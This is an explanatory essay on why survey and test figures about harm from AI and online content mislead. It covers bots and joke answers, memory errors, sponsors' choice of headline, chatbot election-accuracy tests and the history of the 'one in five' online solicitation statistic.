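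Both results have weaknesses. Prolific paid for the first study and supplied the detection tool. The tool had made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by chatbots and 124 completed by people, but Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Westwood's objection that outsiders can't check it because the company has not released it. Gordon's team also recruited people with high approval ratings, presumably the least likely to cheat. In the second study, 2.4% of people whom the researchers had verified in person also failed the tests. Such errors can't explain the 41%, but allowing for them lowers the lowest platform's rate from 6% to about 4%, and perhaps further, since people may be less attentive at home than in front of a researcher.

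Partial help from AI is much more common than full automation. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 34% of participants on one large platform had used a language model for open-ended questions. It is harder to say whether this raises or lowers estimates of harm. A scripted bot that says yes at random inflates them. A good language model would say no when asked if it has a submarine licence, because hardly anybody has one. Its answers also tend to resemble one another, so it might well push the estimate for a rare harm towards zero. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns of data that look human but are distorted by the model.

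For now, careless people are probably a bigger problem than bots. Gordon says so, and so does the psychologist Leib Litman in Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Both were describing paid panels, which have at least some control over who joins. Bots can be a much bigger problem in a consultation open to anyone. Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore found that bots had written 76% of the replies to a British government consultation on smoking, according to University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026).

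### Answering for fun

Some schoolchildren lie in surveys because they find it funny. In the MPR News article *'Mischievous responders' confound research on teens* (2014), a pupil from Ohio describes classmates who joked while filling out an anonymous questionnaire on bullying and drugs and later admitted making up answers.

*Analytic method uncovers pranksters who tamper with surveys*, from the University of Illinois, describes how the educational psychologist Joseph Robinson-Cimpian looked for "mischievous responders", a term he coined, in a 2012 survey of more than 11,800 pupils at 22 high schools in Wisconsin. He picked ten questions with rare answers that a joker might enjoy giving, such as being blind or exceptionally tall, and counted how many of these answers each pupil gave. Only about 2% of pupils gave three or more, but the share was 11.7% among those who said they were lesbian,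 gay, bisexual or questioning, compared with 1.5% among those who said they were heterosexual. Of the pupils with the most extreme answer patterns, 80% claimed to be lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning, and 75% claimed a physical disability.

Removing the 2% greatly changed the findings on suicide. In the full sample, more than 25% of transgender pupils said they frequently thought about killing themselves, compared with 1.2% of other pupils. After the removal, the figure for transgender pupils was under 1%. The gap between heterosexual pupils and lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning pupils shrank by more than two thirds. Robinson-Cimpian, who now publishes as Joseph Cimpian, later found the same kind of inflation in national data, as Medical Xpress (2018) reported.

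Joke answers distort survey results most when the group being studied is small. If 2% of pupils in a school of 1,000 jokingly claim to be both transgender and suicidal, those 20 may outnumber the pupils who really are transgender, and the survey could greatly overstate how many transgender pupils are suicidal. Surveys that ask teenagers whether they have fallen in love with a chatbot, or whether one has told them to hurt someone, are vulnerable to the same error, because the group is small and the questions invite jokes.

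The method can also remove pupils who answered truthfully. A pupil may be exceptionally tall and also suicidal, and some of the pupils who gave three rare answers must have been telling the truth. So the figure of under 1% could be too low, just as 25% was almost certainly too high. Robinson-Cimpian presents the procedure as a sensitivity analysis, which compares the results with and without the suspect pupils to see whether the conclusion holds. *Aspects of Gender and Sexuality in Relation to Experiences of Subjection*, a Finnish study of sexual harassment, uses a simpler filter. Pupils in the two school years surveyed had to be 14 to 16 years old, so the study dropped the 1,449 (2.0%) who gave any other age. This catches only jokers who lie about their age, but it removes very few honest answers.

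### Honest mistakes about time and wording

Sincere respondents also make mistakes, most commonly about when something happened. Vivid events feel recent, so someone asked about the past year may mention a scam from fourteen months ago. Survey researchers call this error *telescoping*. It inflates estimates, especially for shorter periods. If people remember every event as two weeks more recent than it was, a question about the past year actually covers 54 weeks and gives an estimate 4% too high. A question about the past month covers more than six weeks and gives an estimate nearly 50% too high.

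Forgetting, by contrast, lowers the count, and the effect grows as the period lengthens. A person may remember a frightening reply from a chatbot for years but forget a mildly misleading one within days. A question about the past year will therefore tend to overcount dramatic cases and miss minor ones, and the total can't show how large either error is.

The wording of a question can distort results even when people remember perfectly. Someone who answers yes to "Have you ever had a bad experience with AI?" may have had a minor annoyance or a life-changing harm. A broad question therefore counts more experiences, which are less severe on average. Question order can matter too. A person who has just answered ten questions about dangerous chatbots is more likely to remember a bad experience, or to decide that an odd reply must have been one, which is why the EU Kids Online interviewers asked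 their general question first. Mercer notes that inattentive people tend to pick options near the top of a list, so a list that begins with "very often" will produce reports of more frequent harm than the same list reversed.

Parents who answer for their children miss some real cases and report others that their children do not. In the 2010 EU Kids Online data, parents knew about 41% of the real cases, while about 3% to 4% of the other parents believed their child had been affected when the child did not report it. The problem affected 12% of children, and the parents' total was too low. At the same two rates, the parents' figure for a harm that affects 1% of children would be almost 4%, nearly four times too high. This assumes that the child's own answer is the truth and that parents err at the same rate about rarer harms, neither of which is certain. Still, the claim that parents underestimate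 what happens to their children online is right only for fairly common events.

### How much people say they use it

Surveys also ask people how much they use a technology, either to get the denominator of a rate or to see whether heavy users come to more harm. For phones and social media, researchers can compare the answers with logs. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled such comparisons from earlier studies in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*. In their main analysis, which used 66 correlations from 44 studies with 52,007 participants, the average correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38. Perfectly accurate reports would have given a correlation of 1. At 0.38, people's reports account for about 14% of the variation in logged use (0.38 squared).

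Self-reported averages were hardly better. In only three of 49 comparisons was the mean that a group reported within 5% of the mean in its logs. Of the other groups, 23 reported too much use and 23 too little. Across the studies, people reported 1.21 times their logged use, but the confidence interval runs from 0.94 to 1.54, so Parry and colleagues can't say that people generally exaggerate. Researchers could scale the reports down if every group overstated its use by a fifth, but no single correction works for errors that go in both directions.

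Questionnaires on "problematic" use, which ask about things like loss of control, matched the logs even less well, with a correlation of 0.25. This is a less serious problem, because one person can feel out of control after an hour a day while another is content after six. The scales may measure something real other than the amount of use, but researchers shouldn't treat a high score as proof of heavy use.

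If people misjudge their technology use at random, a real connection between use and harm looks weaker than it is. A true correlation of 0.30 between use and distress would shrink to about 0.11 in self-reported data. But the errors may not be random. Parry and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy depended on how heavily a person used the technology, and one in which it varied with well-being. If unhappy people overestimate their use more than happy people do, a survey will link use with unhappiness even where there is no connection.

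Logs can also be wrong, for example when they count an app that runs in the background, but Parry and colleagues still expect them to be less biased than memory. Their review used data mostly from phones and appeared before ChatGPT. People may or may not remember conversations with a chatbot better than the hundreds of times they glance at their phones. It would be unwise to assume that self-reports of chatbot use are much more accurate than the ones in this review until someone has compared them with logs.

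### Harms that go unreported

Other errors push the figure down, and shame is the most familiar. *The Influence of Social Desirability on Sexual Behavior Surveys* reports that when researchers measured pupils to check their answers to a US national school survey, they found that pupils had overstated their height by an average of 2.7 inches. Only 4% had understated it, and many had also understated their weight. The review argues that if teenagers misreport their height, which anyone can see, one shouldn't expect candour about sex. It also quotes, and disagrees with, a researcher who thinks that answers to sexual surveys are mostly truthful. Height is perhaps an odd test, since vanity and shame are different motives. But someone who sent money to a scammer using a cloned voice, or confided in a chatbot for months, has a plausible reason to keep quiet about it.

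Some people don't report harm because they don't know they were harmed. Privacy and careful wording can't uncover the slow harms that the "bothered" question missed, and the patient with the infected gallbladder who never connects the delay with the chatbot's advice will also honestly answer no.

The worst affected may not be in the sample. People who have died can't answer, and people in hospital seldom do. *The impact of non-response bias due to sampling in public health studies*, a Dutch paper on adolescents, notes that those who respond to health surveys generally report better health than those who don't. Pupils who are absent on the day of a school survey are more likely to use tobacco, alcohol or cannabis, according to *Trends in Use of Alcohol and Cigarettes among Danish Adolescents, 2002–2018*, so even a survey with an 87% response rate underestimates use. Researchers usually correct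 for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups, such as young men. That works if the young men who answered are like those who didn't, but not if the harm itself kept people from answering.

If 0.5% of people have been harmed, victims who stay silent or are missing from the sample can lower the figure by at most half a percentage point, whereas false-positive rates like those in Pew's test would add 6 to 10 points. Published figures for sudden, rare harms measured on opt-in panels are therefore very likely too high. In careful interviews with hardly any false positives, the main error is missing victims who are too ashamed to report the harm or aren't in the sample, so the figure is probably too low.

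### What the remedies cost

The best protection against bogus answers is to choose the respondents instead of letting them volunteer. Courtney Kennedy, who runs Pew's work on methods, explains in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that Pew draws home addresses at random, writes to people by post and lets them answer by web or telephone. Someone who used AI to cheat on Pew's panel might earn $22 a month, while a few automated accounts on opt-in panels could in theory bring in $30,000. The letters and telephone calls are expensive and not always worth the money. Kennedy says that opt-in polls can give similar results on what adults as a whole think of the president, but they fail on young adults and on rare behaviours.

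A probability panel also loses most of the people it tries to reach. In a June 2026 survey, 86% of the members Pew contacted responded, but Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) puts the cumulative response rate at 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Nobody knows how much more harm there is among the other 97%. The sample is also small. A harm affecting 0.5% of people would have affected about 17 of the 3,488 respondents, and chance alone could put the estimate anywhere between roughly 0.3% and 0.8%. Pew would need a sample many times larger to detect a rise of a quarter from one year to the next.

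Screening an opt-in panel is much cheaper, but it only partly works and can backfire. In Mercer's test, removing everyone who fell for a trap question cut the share who said yes to nearly everything from 7% to 1%. An automated check before the survey cut it to 2%, but would have turned away nearly half of the respondents. Asking for a name and address and looking the person up in a national voter file raised the share to 12%. Half of the sample refused to give their details, and they were mostly genuine people who valued their privacy, while a fair number of bogus respondents gave details that matched, possibly somebody else's. This is a particular problem for surveys of embarrassing harms, because victims have more reason than most to refuse.

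The standard remedy for errors of memory is *bounded recall*. Interviewers speak to the same people twice, say six months apart, and at the second interview ask only about what has happened since the first. If someone mentions an event that is already in the earlier notes, the interviewer leaves it out. The National Crime Victimization Survey, the source of the low estimate for guns, returns to the same households every six months and for many years used the first interview only to set the boundary. This method requires an extra round of interviews and half a year's delay, and people who move away or lose patience drop out. A simpler substitute is to ask about the time "since New Year" or since another date that everyone remembers.

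Follow-up questions help researchers assess vague or invented claims. An interviewer can ask what the chatbot wrote, when, what the person did next and whether a doctor was involved, and then apply a case definition to the answers. Jokers and bots that click yes at random will struggle to answer, but bots that use a language model won't. The questions take time and can distress people who were harmed, and other respondents learn that saying yes makes the survey longer. If interviewers probe only those who said yes, the estimate can only go down, so they should also ask detailed questions of some people who said no.

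Detailed answers from children bring a duty to act on them. Social Finance's *Measuring exposure to potentially harmful online content among children* describes a pilot for Ofcom in which 109 English schoolchildren filled in a questionnaire in class. The team collected the children's initials in case one of them disclosed something serious. It flagged two responses, and the school followed up with one child because of an answer in a free-text box. Social Finance recommends leaving such boxes out of a larger survey so that children can be fully anonymous and more honest. That is sensible for their welfare, but it removes the best evidence of what happened. The pilot also had the absent-victim problem, because schools chose children who they thought would find the questionnaire easy and whose parents were likely to consent.

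Checking answers against records is the strongest remedy for these errors but the hardest to arrange. Social Finance had logs of every attempt to open a blocked site on 858 school iPads, and used them to design its questionnaire. A few children as young as eight appeared to have tried gambling or pornographic sites. The logs were incomplete because children learn which sites the school blocks and probably visit them on another device. For chatbots, the equivalent record is the conversation, which a respondent could share. But many will refuse, and a researcher can't match an anonymous answer to anybody's records. A team therefore has to choose before it starts between anonymous answers, which people feel freer to give, and answers it can check.

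## Surveys and tests of AI, and who pays for them

Whoever pays for a survey decides which questions to ask, what period to cover and which result to put at the top of the press release. Those decisions can change a figure as much as joke answers, bots and bad memories do. Many of the numbers that politicians and journalists cite about harm from AI come from campaigning charities, regulators and companies with something to sell, and each would find some answers more useful than others.

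### What seven surveys of children measured

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews films, apps and AI products for families, ran three of the surveys in the table below. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports what teenagers said about AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as they might to a friend. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers AI of every kind. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, gives the AI results from a wider survey of screen use.

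The British sources are Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) and *Children's Wellbeing in a Digital World* (2026) by Internet Matters, a non-profit that works on children's online safety. *How common is exposure to content associated with harm among children* is by eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator. The European figures are from the EU Children's Participation Platform's *Eurobarometer survey on teen's screen use and mental health* (2026). Eurobarometer is the European Commission's series of opinion polls. Quotation marks in the table show the exact wording of a question.

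| Survey | Paid for by | Sample | Question | Leading figure on AI or harm | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | Three philanthropic donors | 1,060 Americans aged 13–17 | "How often do you interact with AI companions?" | 72% have used one | Use |
| Common Sense Media | Six philanthropic donors | 1,204 Americans aged 9–17 | "How often, if ever, do you use or interact with any type of AI?" | 86% use AI | Use |
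| Youth AI Safety Institute | Common Sense Media | 1,211 Americans aged 9–17 | Ever used an AI chatbot or companion | Almost half of those aged 9–12 have | Use |
| Ofcom | The regulator | 2,004 British children aged 8–17 | Used a chatbot in the past six months | 81% have | Use |
| eSafety | The regulator | 3,454 Australians aged 10–17 | "Have you ever seen or heard any of the following things online?" | 74% have | Encounter |
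| Internet Matters | The non-profit | 1,270 British children aged 9–16 | Types of harm met online | 68% have met at least one | Encounter |
| EU Children's Participation Platform | European Commission | 26,297 EU teenagers aged 13–18 | Harmful or distressing content met in the past three months | Nine in ten have met some | Encounter |

Four of the main figures are counts of users and three are counts of encounters, but none measures harm. eSafety and Internet Matters also asked about online content in general, whether made by a person or a machine, so their totals can't be used as evidence about AI.

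Ofcom published its survey on the same day as *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), its discussion paper on AI companions. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), a guide for parents and schools from the Irish group Children of the Digital Age, explains that the paper is partly about risks that build up over many conversations, and that the survey does not establish whether AI caused harm. Someone reading both Ofcom documents could easily mistake the 81% for the share of children at risk. Of the children who used chatbots, 53% did so for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to, and a child who wanted company may have enjoyed it. The guide says the 81% covers children aged 8 to 17, while Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the range as 11 to 17.

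Some of the surveys include figures closer to harm later in their reports. Common Sense Media asked 823 young chatbot users whether a chatbot had ever "said or shown you something that you felt wasn't okay", or something not meant for a person of their age. About 140 (17%) said yes. Of those, 33% had told a trusted adult the last time it happened and 53% had not. Those who stayed silent may have been ashamed, or nothing much may have happened. Asking how upset they had been would have helped to separate the two explanations. Common Sense Media writes in its conclusion that even a low rate of such replies means "an enormous number of harmful experiences", but the survey counted encounters with these replies and did not measure the conditional harm rate.

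Robb and Mann came nearer to measuring an effect by asking, "Have you ever felt uncomfortable with something an AI companion has said or done?" Of the 758 users, 34% said yes, with 19% saying it had happened once or twice, 9% occasionally and 6% frequently. The 6% needs particular care because some of those answers may be false. EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) reports that 341 of the 1,060 teenagers came from an opt-in panel and 719 from a probability sample. If 8% of the opt-in members wrongly ticked "frequently", which is about the rate at which Pew's opt-in respondents claimed to have served on an icebreaker, they would account for more than two of the six points.

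eSafety went furthest, and its method resembles the one EU Kids Online used. It asked 743 of the children who had met such content how they felt the last time. Half (51%) reported at least one negative emotion and 12% a positive one, such as interest. Suppose those 743 were typical. Then among 1,000 Australian children, 740 had met the content at some point, about 380 felt something bad on the latest occasion, about 75 felt sad, upset or hurt, and about 45 felt worried, unsafe or scared. A campaigner could quote any of the four numbers accurately, and the largest is more than sixteen times the smallest.

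### Broad definitions and long lists

Robb and Mann defined companions for the teenagers before asking about them. The definition included apps built as companions, such as Character.AI and Replika, and also ChatGPT or Claude when somebody used them as a companion. A boy who once asked ChatGPT how to make up with a friend could therefore count among the 72% who had used one. Only 12% of all the teenagers used companions for emotional or mental-health support, 9% as a friend or best friend, and 8% for romance or flirting, while 46% saw them as a tool or program. Futurism wrongly told its readers that the definition left out general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT, which makes the teenagers' use of companions sound far more intimate than it was.

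The teenagers' comparison of chatbots with friends has a different problem. Robb and Mann report that 31% found conversations with companions at least as satisfying as those with real friends. The stated base is all 1,060 teenagers, including the 28% who had never used a companion, and only 2% gave no answer. So about a quarter of the sample must have rated conversations they had never had, and the 31% mixes experience with opinion. Perhaps these teenagers answered "much less satisfying" because they disliked the idea, in which case the figure for actual users is higher than 31%. Perhaps some guessed.

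Common Sense Media's results show how much measured AI use depends on the definition. In March 2026, 86% of its respondents used some form of AI, but that included the AI summaries above search results, which 75% had come across. For chatbots alone, the figure was 67% overall and 58% among children aged 9 to 12. The October publication put chatbot and companion use in that age group at nearly half. It reported this alongside figures for AI use in free time, so a narrower question may explain the gap better than a fall in use.

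A long list of harms has a similar effect. eSafety's list had eleven items, from sexist remarks to fight videos to violent sexual images, and it told children to include things people had posted as a joke. No single item applied to more than 47% of the children, but 74% had met at least one. The most common item on Internet Matters' list is false information, at 37%, so a child who reads a silly rumour and doesn't believe it is counted as having encountered harm. Internet Matters asked separately whether content was distressing, but the answers don't affect the 68% figure. It found that 67% of the girls and 53% of the boys found violent content distressing or upsetting.

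Totals that count every child who reports at least one harm also respond slowly when things improve. Between 2024 and 2025 the share of British children who had seen explicit sexual content fell from 28% to 21%, and the share who had seen hate speech fell from 29% to 24%. The total stayed at 68%, because a child who stops reporting one harm usually still reports another. Internet Matters summed this up as no change in children's experience of online harm. In the same publication, weekly time online rose from 16 hours in 2022 to 23 hours, but 5 of the 7 extra hours came from three activities the team had just added to the question.

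In the Eurobarometer, AI-generated content topped the list of harmful or distressing things that teenagers had met (39%), ahead of misinformation (35%). "AI-generated" describes how somebody made a picture, not how it affected the person who saw it. Depending on how the interviewer put the question, a girl who found a fake nude of herself and a boy who saw a clip of a cat might both tick the box. More teenagers thought social media had a positive influence on their wellbeing (48%) than a negative one (18%). Among parents, 72% were concerned about harmful content, which is a measure of worry rather than harm.

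### "Ever", and the figure that goes first

Asking whether something has *ever* happened gives a larger number than asking about the past year (74% against 63% in eSafety's survey). A worse problem, for a new technology, is that the share of people who have ever had an experience can hardly fall. Suppose each year 5% of a chatbot's users who have never had a disturbing reply get their first one. After two years almost 10% have had one. The company then halves the rate, and after the third year the share is 12%. A survey repeated that year would show a rise even though the product had become safer. Both Common Sense Media questions about bad replies, which gave 34% and 17%, ask about a lifetime.

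The organisation that runs a survey also chooses its headline. In July 2025 Common Sense Media's was *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), and in June 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) led with the 86% who use AI and the more than four in ten who had never talked with a parent about AI safety. The 2025 data would have supported "Teenagers still prefer their friends" equally well. Among companion users, 80% spent more time with friends than with chatbots, 6% spent less, and 39% had applied in real life a social skill they practised with a companion. Robb and Mann report all of these figures and describe the picture as nuanced. But the organisation's press release, which CHC reprints, also announced that it was backing legislation to ban companions for minors, and a headline about friendship would have fitted poorly with that campaign.

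### Tests with invented users

Testers write messages that a child or a voter might type, send them to a chatbot and grade the replies, so they don't have to wait for a real child to have a bad conversation. Robb and Mann recount that Common Sense Media's testers got sexual material and dangerous advice out of AI companions, and once a recipe for napalm. A single reply like that proves that the safeguards can fail, and a company should fix a failure this serious without waiting to learn how often it happens.

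The failure rate among real users can differ from the rate in a test, because it depends on what users ask. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 500 trick questions and 500 ordinary ones. If the chatbot fails on 40% of the trick questions and 2% of the rest, the tester reports a failure rate of 21%. But if only one real question in fifty resembles a trick question, real users get a bad answer 2.8% of the time. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes the public's experience, and calculating it takes information about real conversations that testers seldom have.

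The American midterm elections of 2026 gave rise to a whole series of tests in which the invented user was a voter, and their headline results ran from 0% to 90%:

- States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports verifiable factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, and in none at all in early 2026.
- Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots. Nearly 36% of answers on elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.
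- Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported on a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated.
- A test for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good found 14% of October's answers on voting logistics wrong or outdated, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026).

The tests differed in their chatbots, dates and questions, and also in what they counted as a failure. Forum AI's two figures, 90% and 36%, show how much that definition matters, because both describe the same answers. A correct answer that relies on a poor source, for example, counts only toward the 90%.

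States United has the opposite problem. Its summary calls the answers incomplete and inconsistent, although it found no factual errors in its second round. The criticism rests on other measures. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, and mentioned the state's official election website in 39.4% of all its answers. States United treats referral to that website as the most important measure, because the office that publishes a deadline also sets the procedure. That reason is sound, though an organisation with less regard for election officials might have chosen a different measure.

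The 0% also needs some explanation. Midway through the second round, Google began to answer many election questions with a bare list of links. It did this for all 79 questions from one invented user, whose account had a history of browsing election-sceptic material. A list of links can't contain a factual error, so some of Google's improvement probably came from answering fewer questions directly. That doesn't explain why ChatGPT's error rate fell from 8.2%. The second round covered three states instead of six, which may have helped, but ChatGPT had most likely become more accurate. Even so, 300 correct answers in a row would be compatible with a true error rate of 1%.

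### Which door the tester used

The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good hired Dewey Digital, which collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 contested races, in English and Spanish. Gardner (2026) announced the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. NPR reported that about one in three answers on voting logistics from Anthropic's Claude were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit answered that it had obtained comparable results on the web version.

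A developer interface lets other companies' software send questions to a model. It can bypass features the maker has added to its own app, such as a search tool, extra instructions or an on-screen notice. Meta raised the same objection to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* in 2024, calling the analysis meaningless because the testers had used developer interfaces. Anthropic was then about to try out a pop-up that sent people with election questions to TurboVote.org, a voting website. No test through the developer interface could have detected it. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT will display voting information from the non-profit Democracy Works, which such tests would probably also miss.

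The objection is reasonable but has limits. Some people use Claude through other companies' products, and for them the developer interface may be the more realistic test. Testers who want large numbers also have a strong reason to automate, because nobody can type 150,000 questions into a web page by hand. The non-profit could settle the matter by publishing separate error rates for each interface, or Anthropic could by testing its own app with the same questions.

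None of these tests tracked what voters did. The harm would be a missed deadline or a wasted journey, and it would affect only people who asked, got a wrong answer and didn't check it. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (ISD, 2026), another of the election tests, cautions that few voters knowingly use chatbots for election information. But States United points out that Google also shows AI answers to people who only meant to search.

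### What each sponsor has to gain

Common Sense Media has conflicting interests. It campaigns for tighter rules, so it gains from alarming findings, but its Youth AI Safety Institute lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among its funders. Common Sense Media acknowledges that some funders make products it tests, but insists that it has complete editorial independence. In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI also agreed to back a single California ballot measure on children and AI, merging two rival proposals. Despite the funding, Common Sense Media has rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. Outsiders can't know whether it would have been harsher without the funding, and the best protection is for it to publish its tests in enough detail for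 others to repeat them.

Companies that sell protection gain when the threat looks large and growing. NewsGuard, which sells ratings of how reliable news sources are, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of its tests on the news in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier (The Next Web, *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, 2026). A chatbot that starts answering news questions it used to refuse will do worse on this measure even if the share of its answers that are false stays the same, so readers also need the refusal rate. Similarly, firms that sell deepfake detectors or filters for fraudulent email can count every message their software blocks, but they have little commercial reason to find out how many of those messages would have fooled anybody.

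Regulators need to show that there is a problem, and later that their rules have reduced it, and a high starting figure helps them do both. eSafety's survey took place before Australia's age restrictions on social media came into force in December 2025, and it will presumably become a baseline. eSafety does, though, call what it counted "content associated with harm", a more careful label than "harm", and it publishes the question and how many people answered it.

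AI companies have the opposite interest. OpenAI describes its election safeguards, including live vote counts from The Associated Press, and says it has kept improving the quality of its answers since 2024. A list of safeguards is evidence of effort, but readers can't learn from it how often a voter gets a wrong date. Companies can also object that any outside test doesn't match real use, while keeping the records of real use to themselves.

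A sponsor can ask a fair question and report the answers honestly, yet still give the public the wrong idea by putting first the answer that most helps the sponsor.

### Why the campaigners' figures are still worth having

Campaign groups are often the first to ask about harm from AI. By spring 2025, Common Sense Media was asking teenagers whether a chatbot had made them uncomfortable. The EU Kids Online survey round that began that spring included questions about AI use but none of this kind. Common Sense Media also works faster. It surveyed children from 18 to 26 March 2026 and published the results on 8 June, while the European network's fieldwork took a year. Because AI products change every few months, rough figures published quickly may be more useful than careful ones that arrive after the chatbot they describe has gone.

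Campaigners can also do careful work. For its 2026 AI survey, Common Sense Media hired the polling firm SSRS, which recruits its panel mainly by drawing home addresses at random, and it published the questions and the number of children who answered each one. The survey's weaknesses are common ones. The typical child finished in about seven minutes, only six children took part in the trial interviews, and parents passed the survey on to their children, so some may have been in the room. A chatbot user who had seen something sexual could well answer "prefer not to say" instead of "yes" with a parent nearby, and 6% chose that option.

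Tests by campaigners can improve products even when they provide little evidence of how often harm occurs. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* credits the organisation's own research with substantially improving the safeguards that Microsoft's Copilot applies to election questions in German. The organisation also complains that barriers to data access greatly restricted its work on other chatbots. Such barriers are a large part of why outsiders test with invented users.

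It is reasonable to believe that about one in six young American chatbot users remembers a reply that seemed unsuitable, but not that chatbots have harmed that many.

### Questions to put to a figure

- What exactly did people have to say yes to, and what is the mildest experience that would qualify?
- Did the question concern use, worry, an encounter or an effect on the person? If it concerned an encounter, did anyone ask what happened next?
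- A share of whom? The 17% of chatbot users who saw something unsuitable is about 11% of all the children in that survey.
- Over what period? A lifetime figure can't show whether a product is getting safer.
- How did the organisation find the people who answered, and who was in the room with them?
- If it was a test, who wrote the questions, did the testers use the product that the public uses, and how often does a real user ask anything similar?
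- What would have happened without the AI?
- Who paid, what did they want before they saw the results, and which figure from the same tables would their opponents have put first?

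## How a survey figure becomes an alarm

Even a careful survey can mislead the public once other people retell its result. The best-known case in children's online safety is the American figure that one in five children online receives a sexual solicitation. The research behind it began with a Senate hearing in March 1998. There, the president of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that works closely with the police, described individual cases of children in danger but knew of no good research on how common they were. Congress told NCMEC to commission some.

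### What the interviewers counted

David Finkelhor, Kimberly Mitchell and Janis Wolak of the University of New Hampshire ran the first Youth Internet Safety Survey between August 1999 and February 2000. They interviewed 1,501 people aged 10 to 17 by telephone, all of whom had been online at least once a month for six months. The full report, NCMEC's *Online Victimization*, defined a sexual solicitation or approach as a request for sexual activity, sexual talk or personal sexual information that was unwanted, or that came from an adult even if the young person welcomed it. The team pooled answers to questions about unwanted sexual talk, requests for sexual acts, close friendships with adults met online, and offers of help with running away.

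| In the past year | Young people | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Received any sexual solicitation or approach | 286 | 19% |
| Received one that left them very or extremely upset or afraid | 72 | 5% |
| Received an "aggressive" one, with contact offline or a request for it | 43 | 3% |
| Received an aggressive one from someone they took to be an adult | about 15 | 1% |
| Had sexual contact as a result | 0 | 0% |

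The 19% includes a 13-year-old girl whom someone asked about her bra size, and a 15-year-old girl whom an older man kept bothering and wanted to meet. It would also include a 17-year-old who enjoyed flirting with an 18-year-old. According to the young people, other minors made 48% of the solicitations and adults made 24%. In the rest, they didn't know the person's age. Only about 12 of the 293 incidents came from someone they knew to be over 25. People lie about their age online, so the true number of older men was probably higher. The researchers acknowledged this but warned against picturing every solicitor as a predator, because much of the behaviour "looks and sounds like the hallways of our high schools".

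In three quarters of the incidents, the young person was not very upset or afraid. But 17% of those who had received a solicitation reported five or more symptoms of depression, twice the share in the whole sample. The survey can't show whether the solicitations caused the symptoms or whether depressed teenagers spent more time in the chat rooms where most solicitations took place.

The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly 24 million young Americans used the internet regularly in 1999. If 0.2% of them, or 48,000 children a year, had sexual contact with someone who had solicited them online, a sample of 1,501 would still have about a one in twenty chance of finding none. NCMEC knew of 785 cases from 1999 in which a child or an adult travelled to meet someone first encountered online. If that were the full national total, about one in twenty surveys of this size would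 find a case. The survey could measure unpleasant messages, but its sample was far too small to measure the crime that worried Congress.

### From solicitation to predator

The official summary, *Highlights of the Youth Internet Safety Survey* (2001), published by the US Department of Justice's juvenile-justice office (OJJDP), set out the 19%, 5%, 3% and zero together. The public mostly heard the 19%. *Spreading "1 in 5" Number Does More Harm Than Good*, a 2008 opinion piece by Haselton, a campaigner against internet censorship, traced some of the retellings. NCMEC's own banner advertisements read "Each year 1 in 5 children is sexually solicited online", which is hard to read as including a rude question from a classmate. On the ABC News website this became "Authorities Say 1 in 5 Children Has Been Approached By Online Predators". A county government's safety site in Virginia attributed the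 approaches to "a pedophile".

NCMEC never used the words "predator" or "pedophile" when it cited the one-in-five figure. As a campaigning organization, it had an interest in a striking number, but Haselton doubted that it was trying to frighten people into donating and thought it believed the figure did good. He still held NCMEC partly responsible for how people repeated its claim, because anyone could have predicted it.

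By 2006 the number was in a bill, the Deleting Online Predators Act. It would have made schools and libraries that took a federal internet subsidy block children's access to social networking sites and chat rooms, unless an adult supervised or a parent consented. The bill's first finding, printed in the Congressional Record's *Deleting Online Predators Act of 2006* (2006), is that sexual predators approach minors through such sites and that "one in five children has been approached sexually on the Internet". The bill attributes this to the Attorney General, so a reader could not tell that the figure came from a survey or what the survey had asked.

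Two weeks earlier, Representative Paul Gillmor had credited Finkelhor at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *H.R. 5319, The Deleting Online Predators Act of 2006* (2006), but he called the study recent and said that the solicitations had happened "in the past year". The interviews were more than six years old and described the chat rooms of 1999, whereas the bill's main target was MySpace, which did not exist until 2003. The chairman, Fred Upton, added that 50,000 predators were "prowling for children online" at any moment, introducing the figure only with "It is estimated".

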